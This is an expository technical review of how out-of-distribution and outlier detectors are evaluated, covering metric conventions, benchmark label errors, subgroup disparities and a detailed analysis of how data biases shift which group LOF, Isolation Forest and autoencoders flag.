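Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that every paper they reviewed for *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* reported AUROC. Many papers add the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct over all detection rates. Most also report an error rate at one threshold, usually FPR@95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%.

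Papers differ on which class they call "positive". If valid inputs are positive, the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs the detector misses. If foreign inputs are positive, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of valid inputs that raise a false alarm. The two can differ greatly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated a detector that raised false alarms on 46% of valid inputs when its threshold caught 95% of foreign ones, but missed 80% of foreign inputs when its threshold accepted 95% of valid ones.

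Even a paper's own definition may not make clear which error its FPR@95 measures. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats foreign images as positive but describes FPR@95 as the error when 95% of valid images are classified correctly. Taken literally, that error would always be 5%, because it is the share of valid images classified wrongly. The reported figures for individual sets of tissue images are all whole multiples of 1/251, and the test has 251 valid tissue images and far more foreign ones. The figures must therefore be the share of valid images wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of foreign images.

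The convention also determines whether anyone could use the threshold in practice. A hospital can use its calibration set to find the threshold that accepts 95% of valid patients. To find the one that catches 95% of patients unlike the training data, it would need to know which of those patients will arrive. In a benchmark, this second threshold changes with every out-of-distribution dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a fair test should keep one threshold for all such datasets.

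AUROC avoids the choice of threshold, but it doesn't measure how far apart the scores for valid and foreign inputs are. Two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap between those scores and the other hardly any. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose averaging the false-alarm and miss rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Two simulated detectors with the same AUROC of 0.955 had average errors of 19% and 43%. A drawback is that squaring every score changes the average error, even though squaring the threshold as well would leave every decision the same.

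### How common foreign inputs are, and what errors cost

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the proportion of foreign inputs, whereas AUROC and FPR@95 do not. Benchmarks often contain more foreign inputs than valid ones, the reverse of what a detector would encounter in use. In OpenMIBOOD's surgery benchmark, the foreign datasets average 59 times as many images as the valid test set. If a detector caught 80% of foreign images and flagged 5% of valid ones, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. In a hospital where one image in 100 is foreign, the same detector would flag 80 foreign images and 495 valid ones out of every 10,000, so only 14% of its flags would be correct.

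The area under the precision–recall curve can also be misleadingly high when the positive class is much more common than the other. With 59 foreign images for each valid one, a detector that assigned scores at random would get an area of about 0.98 if foreign images were the positive class. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore compute the area twice, once with each class as positive, and report the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low.

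None of these measures accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 catches 60% of foreign patients at a threshold that flags 1% of valid ones, and 95% at a threshold that flags 20%. Among 1,000 patients, ten of them foreign, the second threshold misses 3.5 fewer foreign patients on average but causes 188 more false alarms. It is worth using only if a miss does more harm than about 54 false alarms. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade for a dangerous infection but not for a poorly exposed X-ray.

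### How 5% overall can be 60% for one group

A pooled false-alarm rate is an average over groups, weighted by their size. Suppose 5% of valid patients belong to one group and the detector flags 60% of them. If the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, the rate r for everyone else satisfies

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95\,r = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 2.1\%$$

Out of 10,000 valid patients, the detector flags 300 of the 500 in the group and 200 of the other 9,500. The overall false alarm rate is 5%, but a patient in the group is about 28 times as likely as anyone else to get a false alarm. Reducing the group's rate to 5% while leaving everyone else's unchanged would lower the overall rate to 2.3%. Judged by overall rate, a second detector that flagged 5% of every group would look worse than this improved one and no better than the original.

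Pooled AUROC hides differences between groups in the same way. If a group makes up 5% of valid patients and has an AUROC of 0.5, it lowers the pooled value only from 0.97 to about 0.95.

Pooling can also hide misses. If a new disease makes up 5% of the foreign inputs in a test, a detector can miss every case of it and still catch 95% of foreign inputs. Whoever assembles the test chooses that share, because there is no natural proportion of foreign inputs to copy.

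### Choosing the foreign data

Researchers have to test detectors on examples of inputs that nobody can list in advance. They often divide these examples into *far* sets, which differ from the valid data in both content and style, and *near* sets, which resemble it. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) warns that easy test sets make detectors look better than they would perform on realistic tasks, and it builds tests at graded levels of difficulty for 525 classifiers.

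A detector can also learn to recognise one foreign dataset without learning to recognise foreign inputs in general. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) showed this in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* with a scheme called OD-test, which uses one dataset as valid, a second as foreign for setting the threshold and other parameters, and a third as foreign for the final test. An ordinary classifier trained to tell the first two apart was almost perfect at that task, but when the third dataset replaced the second, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method in the study averaged less than 80%.

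Some later benchmarks are less strict. OpenMIBOOD uses different images for tuning and testing, but takes both from the same foreign datasets. Its highest-ranked method learns how to weight a neural network's layers from valid and foreign images, so it may benefit from being tuned on the same kinds of foreign image it is tested on.

The labels in these tests can be wrong, because images labeled as unlike the training data can contain objects from its categories. Many tests use ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the data a detector should accept. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 images from each of the datasets that researchers commonly use as the data it should reject. Ignoring unclear cases, 59.5% of the images from a dataset of places and 57.0% from a dataset of species contained an object from an ImageNet-1k category,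 compared with 2.5% from a dataset of plants.

If 57% of the supposedly foreign images are valid, a detector that accepts 95% of valid images and catches every foreign one will seem to miss 54% of the set. These labelling mistakes also count against better models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet category, so the detector was right to accept the image, but the test counted this as a miss. A weaker network mistook the animal for a monkey, with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images themselves.

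In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite mistake, foreign images labelled as valid, and found 655 among the 50,000 images used to validate ImageNet classifiers. They then tested one strong classifier with 21 detectors, setting the threshold to accept 95% of valid images. The lowest miss rate was 1.2% on the plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images. All three figures are optimistic because they chose the best detector separately for each dataset.

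The new images are hard partly because people had already mistaken them for members of a valid category when they entered the collection. They therefore give a useful estimate of how a detector fails on lookalikes, but a poor one of how often it fails on foreign inputs in general. They also show why AUROC alone is not enough. The classifier's best AUROC on these images was 0.842, slightly higher than the 0.833 it reached on another difficult set, but its lowest miss rate was about 17 percentage points worse than the 48.2% it reached on that other set.

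Detection is hard partly because the foreign inputs aren't known in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to written category names. The best of these missed 51% of foreign images when a language model supplied names of plausible foreign categories, but only 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names. A hospital could describe known diseases that its model omits, but it couldn't do this for diseases nobody has named yet.

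### What current benchmarks find

OpenMIBOOD contains 14 datasets in three benchmarks, based on tissue slides, gallbladder surgery and brain scans. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors, and the table gives the AUROC for six on near foreign images, such as tissue from other cancers, unfamiliar surgical instruments or brains damaged by stroke. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions in which training images vary.

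| Score | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

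Softmax confidence beat both distance scores in the long-tailed tests of Udayangani and colleagues, but here it was barely better than guessing. The surgery results suggest why. When the model labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% for valid images and 94% for foreign images of robotic instruments, because the foreign instruments had features close to those of graspers.

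The many-layer Mahalanobis score has the highest average, but it has a weakness that matters for rare diseases. Of the tissue benchmark's seven near foreign sets, five differed from the valid images in scanner or staining method as well as tissue type, and the score's AUROC on these was about 0.99 or higher. The other two differed only in tissue type, and the AUROC was 0.715 and 0.738. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the method mostly detects changes in how an image was made. A hospital that wanted to catch an unfamiliar cancer on its own scanner should expect an AUROC closer to the lower two.

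Rankings also depend on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four sets of photographs, using two types of network and several training methods. It grouped foreign datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the valid data, measured in the features of a separate image model. Images of house numbers, for example, were at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from a larger set of photographs.

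For convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, energy and the largest logit worked best on near sets. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the sets got farther from the training data. For vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, scores based on reconstruction error often did best on middle and far sets. Dividing the sets only into near and far hid part of this pattern. In one case, eight scores were statistically tied on far images under the two-way division, but under the three-way division one score did best at middle distance and two others did best at far distance.

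Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which detectors would work well for a new network from the geometry of its training features, without any foreign data. They trained the predictor on one convolutional network and tested it on another. The predictor shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores on average, and the researchers compared the best score on each shortlist with the best of all 22. The shortfall was 55% smaller on near sets and 80% smaller on far sets than with the strongest single fixed choice. A random shortlist also beat that fixed choice, though by less, so part of the gain came from having several scores to choose from. On 47 ImageNet models, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size, so it is not yet a general way to choose a detector.

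### Scoring a detector by the errors it prevents

Guérin and colleagues' argument that a detector should target the model's errors also applies to how researchers test it. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that many papers state this goal but test only whether detectors recognise inputs from a different dataset. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears receives an image of an ape species that was not in its training data. People can disagree about whether the image is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier calls it an ape. Jaeger and colleagues would judge the detector by whether it accepts the image when the classifier is right and flags it when the classifier is wrong.

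The hospital can also use this to tell whether flagging a rare but valid patient was useful, but only after it learns whether the prediction was correct.

One measure is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Another is the area under the risk–coverage curve. To compute it, researchers sort the N inputs from the least to the most unusual and accept them one at a time. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) defines it, the risk after k inputs is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, and the area is the average of these risks:

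$$R_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e_{(i)}, \qquad \text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N R_k$$

Here $e_{(i)}$ is 1 if the prediction for the ith input in this order is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model is wrong about two of five patients. If the detector gives those two the highest scores, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is 0.13. If it gives them the lowest scores, the area is 0.71.

The area depends on both the quality of the detector and the accuracy of the model, as *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out. Suppose a second model is wrong about only one of the five patients, and its detector gives that patient the second-highest score. The area is 0.09, better than the first detector's 0.13, although the first detector ranked the errors perfectly and the second did not. AUROC for errors can mislead in a different way, by improving when the system gets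 worse. Some detectors require changes to how the model is trained, and Jaeger and colleagues note that a change that damages the model may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC.

When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods across new categories, corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes, plain softmax confidence was the best overall. Its poor results in OpenMIBOOD are consistent with this, because confidence naturally reflects how hard a familiar image is to classify but is a poor guide to whether an image is foreign. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that scores based on the model's probabilities were best at catching errors on valid images but seldom best at detecting foreign ones.

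A system can also do well on failure detection by withholding predictions from a particular group. If it withholds 10% of all predictions, it could withhold every prediction for a group that makes up 5% of patients. If the model was often wrong about that group, the risk–coverage curve would improve, but it would not show that the group had stopped receiving predictions.

### How many patients a subgroup estimate needs

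Reporting results by group reveals such differences only if the groups are large enough. Suppose the hospital tests its detector on 1,000 valid patients, 20 of them under 30, and the detector flags three of the 20. The observed false-alarm rate is 15%, but an exact 95% binomial interval runs from 3% to 38%. If the detector had flagged none, the interval would still extend up to 17%.

For larger groups, the interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on either side of the observed rate p. To estimate a 5% rate to within 2 percentage points, the hospital would need about 460 valid patients under 30. Since they make up 2% of all patients, the hospital would have to test about 23,000 people to find that many. To estimate the group's miss rate, it would also need hundreds of young patients who really are foreign, and these may be almost impossible to find.

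The number of group members needed depends on the size of the difference. The hospital would need about 185 to have an 80% chance of detecting that a group's false-alarm rate is 10% when the usual rate is 5%. Ten would be enough for the earlier example of 60% against 2.1%. At a 60% rate, the detector would almost certainly flag at least two of the ten, which would happen less than 2% of the time at a 2.1% rate. The hospital can therefore find extreme disparities with small samples, though it cannot use them to show that a group is safe.

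*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses a statistical test based on group size. It was developed for decisions such as hiring, but it can also be applied to a detector's flags, which are yes-or-no outcomes too. The method counts the flagged and unflagged people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the Wald test, which assumes that the estimated difference in flag rates is approximately Gaussian. At a 5% flag rate, a group would need about 600 members to have 30 flagged.

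For smaller groups, the method uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior distribution over the possible rates, updates it with the four counts, and draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution. If zero falls outside the middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates, the test reports a disparity.

Suppose the detector flags three of the 20 young patients and 47 of the other 980. With the default flat prior, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 31 percentage points, so the test barely detects a disparity. Yet if young patients had the same 4.8% flag rate as everyone else, the detector would still flag three or more of the 20 about 7% of the time. The flat prior treats a flag rate of 90% as being as plausible as one of 5%, which raises the estimate for the small group from 15% to 18%. Ferrara and colleagues allow other priors, and one based on past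 flag rates would be more sensible for rare events such as flags.

They also calculate how large a group must be for any result to be convincing. If a system gives 90% of all people an unfavourable decision, even a group whose members all receive one needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage. The same limit makes it hard to show that a detector flags a group too rarely. With an overall flag rate of 5%, the hospital would need a group of about 72 members to show this, even if none were flagged.

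Testing many groups, like checking many features, raises the chance of at least one false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 64%. A stricter threshold for each test would reduce it but require even larger groups.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

A hospital can compare only the groups it has recorded. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tried to find unrecorded groups automatically. They sorted images into 15 clusters using image features from a separate pre-trained model and the predictions of the classifier under test. They learned the clusters on one set of images and measured the classifier's accuracy on another.

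One test of the method used chest X-rays with two kinds of artificial mark, both added more often to images of patients with the disease. The classifier learned to rely on the marks. Comparing its accuracy on images with and without one mark missed the much larger differences caused by the other. The method's clusters revealed those differences without labels for either mark. On real photographs of skin lesions, the method found a cluster of 738 images on which the classifier was 5% accurate. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have labelled almost all the benign ones as malignant.

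Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied the approach to a model for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across recorded groups, such as those based on age, race or X-ray angle, but from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups. The smallest discovered group had 223 images.

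The wider range is partly due to the clustering method. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly identified only 2% of normal ones, because it labelled nearly every image positive. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it could create such a group simply by grouping images the model had labelled positive. More informatively, the model also ranked the images in this group poorly, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall. Other groups corresponded to recognisable features, such as side views or medical devices, and some had no explanation in the available records.

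Clustering works less well for very small groups, because they contain too few examples to form a cluster of their own. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *Mining the Minoria*, propose a different search for tables of numbers. They look for a weighted sum of the features whose values are lopsided, with most records close together and a few in a long tail. They measure this by

$$\text{skew}=\frac{3\,(\text{mean}-\text{median})}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

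If the model is unusually inaccurate in the tail, a person reviews the misclassified records and decides whether they represent a meaningful group. In crime records from Chicago, one such tail consisted mostly of white people. The search covers only weighted sums, so it could miss a small group whose records lie among everyone else's, such as the 150 young patients recovering from the same spinal operation.

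## How data biases change which group is flagged

Comparing flag rates can show that a detector treats two groups differently, but not why. To look for causes, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated clean data in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, introduced one flaw at a time and recorded which group each detector flagged. The results depended on both the flaw and the detector. When they shrank one group, Isolation Forest and an autoencoder flagged it more often, but Local Outlier Factor flagged it less often.

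### How the three detectors score a point

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) measures local density by the distances between neighbours. Let the k-distance of a point be the distance to its kth-nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is either the distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger:

$$\text{RD}_k(p,o)=\max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ \text{dist}(p,o)\}$$

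The local density at p, written LRD, is one divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours, $N_k(p)$. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by p's own:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p)=\frac{\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\text{LRD}_k(o)}{\text{LRD}_k(p)}$$

A score near 1 means that p lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions. An outlier scores well above 1.

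Isolation Forest cuts the data at random. Each tree picks a random feature, cuts it at a random value between the lowest and highest present, and repeats this within each part until every record is alone. If $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate a record x, and each tree uses ψ records, the score is

$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)}$$

where $c(\psi)$ is a typical number of cuts for a tree of that size. Fewer cuts give a higher score.

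For data with a single feature, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, worked out the expected number of cuts exactly, assuming that each tree uses all the data and has no depth limit. With n different values, the number for the value $x_i$ is a sum over the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring values:

$$E[h(x_i)]=\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{g_j}{r_{ij}}$$

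Here $g_j$ is the length of the jth gap, and $r_{ij}$ is the distance from $x_i$ to that gap's far end. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) describes this ratio as the gap's apparent size from $x_i$.

Suppose 25 patients have laboratory values of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 24, while seven others have values of 100, 104, 108 and so on up to 124. The two clusters are equally wide, but the second is much sparser. Two more patients have values of 34 and 134, each ten units above the nearest cluster. The table gives their scores, with k = 2 for LOF.

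| Patient | LOF | Expected cuts | Isolation Forest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the dense cluster | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.42 |
| Middle of the sparse cluster | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.55 |
| Ten units above the dense cluster | 7.0 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Ten units above the sparse cluster | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.71 |

LOF treats the two ordinary patients alike, because each is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. But it gives the outlier beside the sparse cluster a much lower score than the other outlier, because a ten-unit gap is less unusual where ordinary gaps are four units. Isolation Forest gives both outliers high scores, but it also scores the ordinary patient in the sparse cluster higher than the one in the dense cluster.

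That last difference comes more from the number of patients than from their spacing. If the second cluster had 25 patients, still four units apart, its middle patient would need 7.2 cuts, compared with 8.2 for the middle patient of the dense cluster. Stretching a cluster increases all the distances within it in the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same.

A deep autoencoder is a neural network that gives reconstruction scores. If $G(x)$ is the network's rebuilt version of a record x, the score is the squared error, and training minimises the sum of these errors over all N records:

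$$s(x)=\lVert x-G(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-G(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Because the loss is a sum, a large group influences the network more than a small one. An extreme case is an autoencoder that can only rebuild every patient as the same value. The value with the lowest total squared error for the 32 patients in the two clusters is their mean, about 34. The squared error is then about 480 for the middle of the dense cluster and 6,100 for the middle of the sparse one. With equal numbers in the two clusters, both errors would be 2,500. A real autoencoder can learn more than one pattern, but when its capacity is limited, it favours the patterns of the larger group for the same reason.

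### Masking

Outliers that lie close together can make one another look ordinary, which is called *masking*. Suppose m outliers form a cluster. If k is no larger than about m, each outlier's nearest neighbours are other outliers that are just as crowded as it is, so its LOF score is about 1. LOF can detect the cluster only if k is large enough for the comparison to include ordinary records.

Ding and colleagues derive the expected score of an outlier when k exceeds m. If ordinary records in the group are a distance d apart, and outliers are a distance Δ from ordinary records, their result simplifies to

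$$\text{LOF}\approx\frac{m}{k}+\Bigl(1-\frac{m}{k}\Bigr)\frac{\Delta}{d}$$

With 100 outliers, k = 240 and Δ six times d, the score is about 3.9. It falls if the cluster contains more outliers or if ordinary records are farther apart.

Masking also affects Isolation Forest. Zheng and colleagues show that, for a cluster of $n_1$ outliers at the edge of one-dimensional data, the gap Isolation Forest needs to detect them all grows in proportion to $n_1^2$. Szalai and Horváth note that building each tree-based model from a small subsample reduces masking, because each subsample contains only a few points from any one cluster.

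### Two groups of 1,000

Ding and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, the disadvantaged group. In both groups, the same share of people, 5% or 10%, were outliers whom the detector was supposed to flag. Each person had 15 features of three kinds:

- Five *proxy* features depended on group membership but not on whether someone was an outlier. They averaged 5 in group A and 20 in group B.
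- Five *relevant* features differed between outliers and everyone else. They averaged 0 for ordinary people.
- Five *irrelevant* features were random noise.

All the features had a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary people. In one version of the data, the outliers were clustered, and their relevant features averaged 3. In the other, they were scattered, and a random selection of their relevant features had greater variance. Clustered outliers could represent people colluding in fraud, and scattered ones unrelated cases.

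Ding and colleagues call a detector fair if its flags depend only on the relevant features. This standard is hard to meet because the detectors received all 15 features with no indication of which were relevant. Group membership was not one of those features, but it could be predicted almost perfectly from the proxies.

The study tested LOF, Isolation Forest, a deep autoencoder and FairOD, an autoencoder with extra training terms that push it towards equal treatment of groups. Each detector flagged as many people as there were true outliers, so every false alarm meant a missed outlier. Overflagging one group can therefore also reduce detection in the other.

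Ding and colleagues used the true labels to tune LOF and the autoencoder for the highest AUROC on the whole population, so that the effects of a badly chosen setting would not be mistaken for effects of the data. They left Isolation Forest at its usual settings of 100 trees with 256 records each. For FairOD, they chose the best compromise between AUROC and equality. They averaged the results over ten simulations for LOF and Isolation Forest, and five for the autoencoders.

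Tuning with true labels gave LOF an advantage it would not have in practice. In the tests that removed clustered outliers from group B, the reported k was always 40 more than the total number of outliers. A hospital could not set k this way, because it would not know how many outliers it had.

The table shows which group each standard detector performed worse on after Ding and colleagues altered group B. For clustered outliers, "worse" mainly means more false alarms or less precise flags.

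| Change to group B | LOF | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | A | B, strongly | B |
| Fewer outliers | B | B | B |
| Noisier measurements, clustered outliers | Little difference | B, slightly | Little difference |
| Noisier measurements, scattered outliers | B | B | B |
| Misreported membership | B, strongly | B, slightly | B |

### Fewer people in one group

Ding and colleagues made the groups differ in size by deleting members of group B at random, with probabilities from 1% to 80%. At 80%, about 200 members remained, including 24 outliers.

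Isolation Forest flagged the shrunken group far more often. It still caught most of the group's outliers, but it also raised many more false alarms. The study informally rated the loss of overall detection from zero to three arrows. With clustered outliers, Isolation Forest got three arrows, LOF got two, and the autoencoders got none. With scattered outliers, Isolation Forest got two and LOF got one.

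A small group is easy to isolate because each tree contains few of its members. With equal groups, a tree of 256 records holds about 128 people from group B, compared with about 43 after the deletion. By the one-dimensional formula, isolating the middle member of an evenly spaced cluster then takes about two fewer cuts. In the hospital with 200 patients under 30 among its 10,000 training records, a typical tree would contain only five of them.

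The autoencoder also flagged group B more often and raised more false alarms for it. Group B's share of the training records fell from half to a sixth, so errors on its members added less to the total loss and the network rebuilt them less accurately. The difference between groups was smaller than with Isolation Forest. FairOD kept the flag rates and the shares of outliers caught roughly equal across the two groups.

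LOF flagged group B less often, and its false alarms shifted to group A. Ding and colleagues attribute this to masking. As ordinary members of group B become more spread out, the group's outliers stand out less, so their LOF scores fall. Since the total number of flags is fixed, some then go to ordinary members of group A.

### What the propositions prove

Ding and colleagues support the explanation for LOF with a proposition about two groups of equal size and equal outlier rates, in which group B's members are spaced further apart. If outliers are equally far from ordinary people in both groups, and k exceeds the number of outliers in each, LOF scores group A's outliers higher. This follows from the masking equation. With Δ = 6, k = 240 and 100 outliers per group, group A's outliers score 3.9 at a spacing of 1, and group B's score 2.2 at a spacing of 2. If group B's spacing is 6, its outliers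 score 1, the same as ordinary members.

This result applies more directly to a naturally sparse group than to one that has lost members. In the simulation, deleting 80% of group B reduced its outliers from about 100 to 24, which should make them easier to detect, by the same equation. With k set to 154, as in that test, the term Δ/d has a weight of 84% for group B and 35% for group A. Sparser spacing and fewer outliers therefore have opposite effects, and the proposition does not show which is stronger.

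The size of k may be another reason for the result. A neighbourhood of 154 people covers most of the 200 who remained in group B, but only a small part of group A. The comparison was therefore much less local for group B.

A second proposition, about Isolation Forest, is less convincing. A random cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, so a tree is more likely to cut between two outliers in a sparse group. Ding and colleagues infer that these outliers have shorter paths and therefore higher scores.

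Zheng and colleagues' exact formula does not support this step. A cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap while both groups are still together, but once the tree has separated them, the group with wider gaps also has a proportionally wider range. For an outlier at a fixed distance from its group, wider spacing can increase the number of cuts. In the earlier example, the 24 gaps in a cluster of 25 patients add 1.2 cuts to the path of an outlier ten units away if each gap is one unit long, and 2.2 if each is four units.

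The difference between the groups can also shrink as features are added, contrary to the proposition, which has it growing. The proof divides $D^h-d^h$, where D and d are the spacings in the two groups, by the product of the ranges of the h features. It treats that product as roughly constant, but the product grows with h. If D is 4% of each feature's range and d is 1%, the difference falls from 3% with one feature to 0.15% with two.

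These problems do not affect the simulation result, in which Isolation Forest overflagged the smaller group. The group's small size explains this better than its spread does, so a real group that is more spread out but no smaller may not be overflagged in the same way.

All the propositions make the strong simplifying assumptions that the groups are far apart in their proxy features and that every pair of people of a given kind is the same average distance apart. The proofs for LOF also replace the average of a ratio with the ratio of averages, which is generally only approximate. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real data would rarely be so uniform. They do not analyse the autoencoders mathematically.

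### Fewer outliers in one group

In the next test, Ding and colleagues deleted only outliers from group B. This could represent fraud that investigators are worse at detecting in one group, or a real difference in how common fraud is. At the highest setting, group A had 100 outliers and group B had 20.

When the outliers were clustered, LOF caught a smaller share of them in group A than in group B, because group A's cluster was larger and its members masked one another more. With k = 160 and Δ six times d, the masking equation gives scores of 2.9 for outliers in group A and 5.4 for those in group B. When the outliers were scattered, masking disappeared, and the groups had similar detection and false-alarm rates.

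All four detectors were less precise for group B, whether the outliers were clustered or scattered. They flagged the group more often than its reduced share of outliers justified. Overall detection hardly changed because most of the data stayed the same, so a hospital that checked only pooled AUROC would have no reason to suspect a problem.

This test also shows why equal flag rates are a poor goal when outlier rates differ. At the highest setting, there were 120 flags for 1,920 people. Flagging both groups at the same rate would give group B about 58 flags for 20 outliers, so at least 38 would be false alarms. Group A would get about 62 flags for 100 outliers, so the detector would miss at least 38. FairOD pushes towards equal flag rates, and it was also less precise for group B.

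### Noisier or shifted measurements

Poor instruments can make one group's measurements more variable. Ding and colleagues simulated this by increasing the variance of group B's proxy and relevant features by a factor of up to six when outliers were clustered and up to three when they were scattered.

With scattered outliers, every detector raised more false alarms in group B and caught fewer of its outliers. The extra variance put some ordinary members in the same outer region as the true outliers. Overall detection fell by two arrows for Isolation Forest and both autoencoders, and by one for LOF.

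The data biases affected the detectors much less when outliers were clustered. LOF ranked the outliers in group A above those in group B, but still caught nearly all of both. Isolation Forest made slightly more errors on group B, and the autoencoders showed no notable difference between the groups.

However, this apparent robustness is partly due to an easier test. To keep clustered outliers distinguishable from noisy ordinary people, Ding and colleagues raised the average of the outliers' relevant features from 3 to 10. This moved the centre of the outlier cluster from about 7 to about 22 units away from ordinary people. The results therefore do not show how well the detectors would perform on noisy data if clustered outliers were as close to ordinary people as in the other tests.

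Ding and colleagues also tested a systematic error, adding up to 8 to each of group B's relevant features. This had almost no effect on any detector. Everyone in group B shifted by the same amount, so distances within the group stayed the same, and the proxies already separated group B from group A.

This result depends on the groups forming separate clusters. If a clinic's faulty machine overstated a blood measurement, but the clinic's patients were otherwise similar to everyone else, the detector would have no separate cluster to compare them with. The shift could then make ordinary patients look like outliers. Ding and colleagues state that the groups must be separate, but they did not test overlapping groups.

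### Misreported membership

People who fear discrimination may hide their group membership and change related details to match. To simulate this, Ding and colleagues selected up to 40% of group B and replaced a random subset of each person's proxy features with values typical of group A. A selected person might then have two proxies typical of group A and three typical of group B.

This broke group B into many small clusters. There are 31 ways to replace at least one of five features, so if all were equally likely, 400 people would form clusters of about 13. People with all five features replaced would look like members of group A, but those with only some replaced would be unlike either group.

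LOF was extremely sensitive to misreporting. As misreporting increased, it flagged more of the small clusters and eventually nobody in group A. It therefore missed outliers in both groups and raised many false alarms in group B.

The choice of k helps explain why. LOF needed a large k to detect true outliers in clusters of 100, and these tests used 240. But a neighbourhood of 240 extends far beyond a cluster of 13 ordinary people. Replacing even one proxy moved someone about 15 units from the rest of group B, more than twice the distance between ordinary people and the true outliers. Ding and colleagues prove, under the simplified conditions of their other propositions, that ordinary members of sufficiently small clusters can get higher LOF scores than true outliers.

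Isolation Forest performed better because it cuts one feature at a time. A person who misreported had values typical of group A or group B on every proxy, so the tree needed cuts on more than one proxy to separate the unusual combination. Cuts on the relevant features could still isolate the true outliers. Isolation Forest therefore raised only slightly more false alarms in group B and kept its overall detection high.

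The autoencoder had to compress many more combinations of features. It reconstructed members of group B less accurately, flagged more of them and became less accurate overall. FairOD balanced the flag rates and the shares of outliers caught between the groups better than the other detectors did, but it still raised more false alarms in group B. A detector that treats two broad groups equally may still treat the smaller clusters within them unequally.

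A hospital could see the same effect even if nobody misreported anything. Patients under 30 might include students, professional athletes and people with inherited diseases, each group with a distinct pattern of measurements. A detector could flag nearly everyone in one of these groups while flagging only a moderate share of patients under 30 overall.

### Is the data or the detector to blame?

Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed data are not the only cause of unfair detection. Each flaw they introduced creates a difference between groups that could also arise naturally. Even in an accurate sample of the population, one group may be smaller, have fewer outliers, vary more or contain more distinct subgroups.

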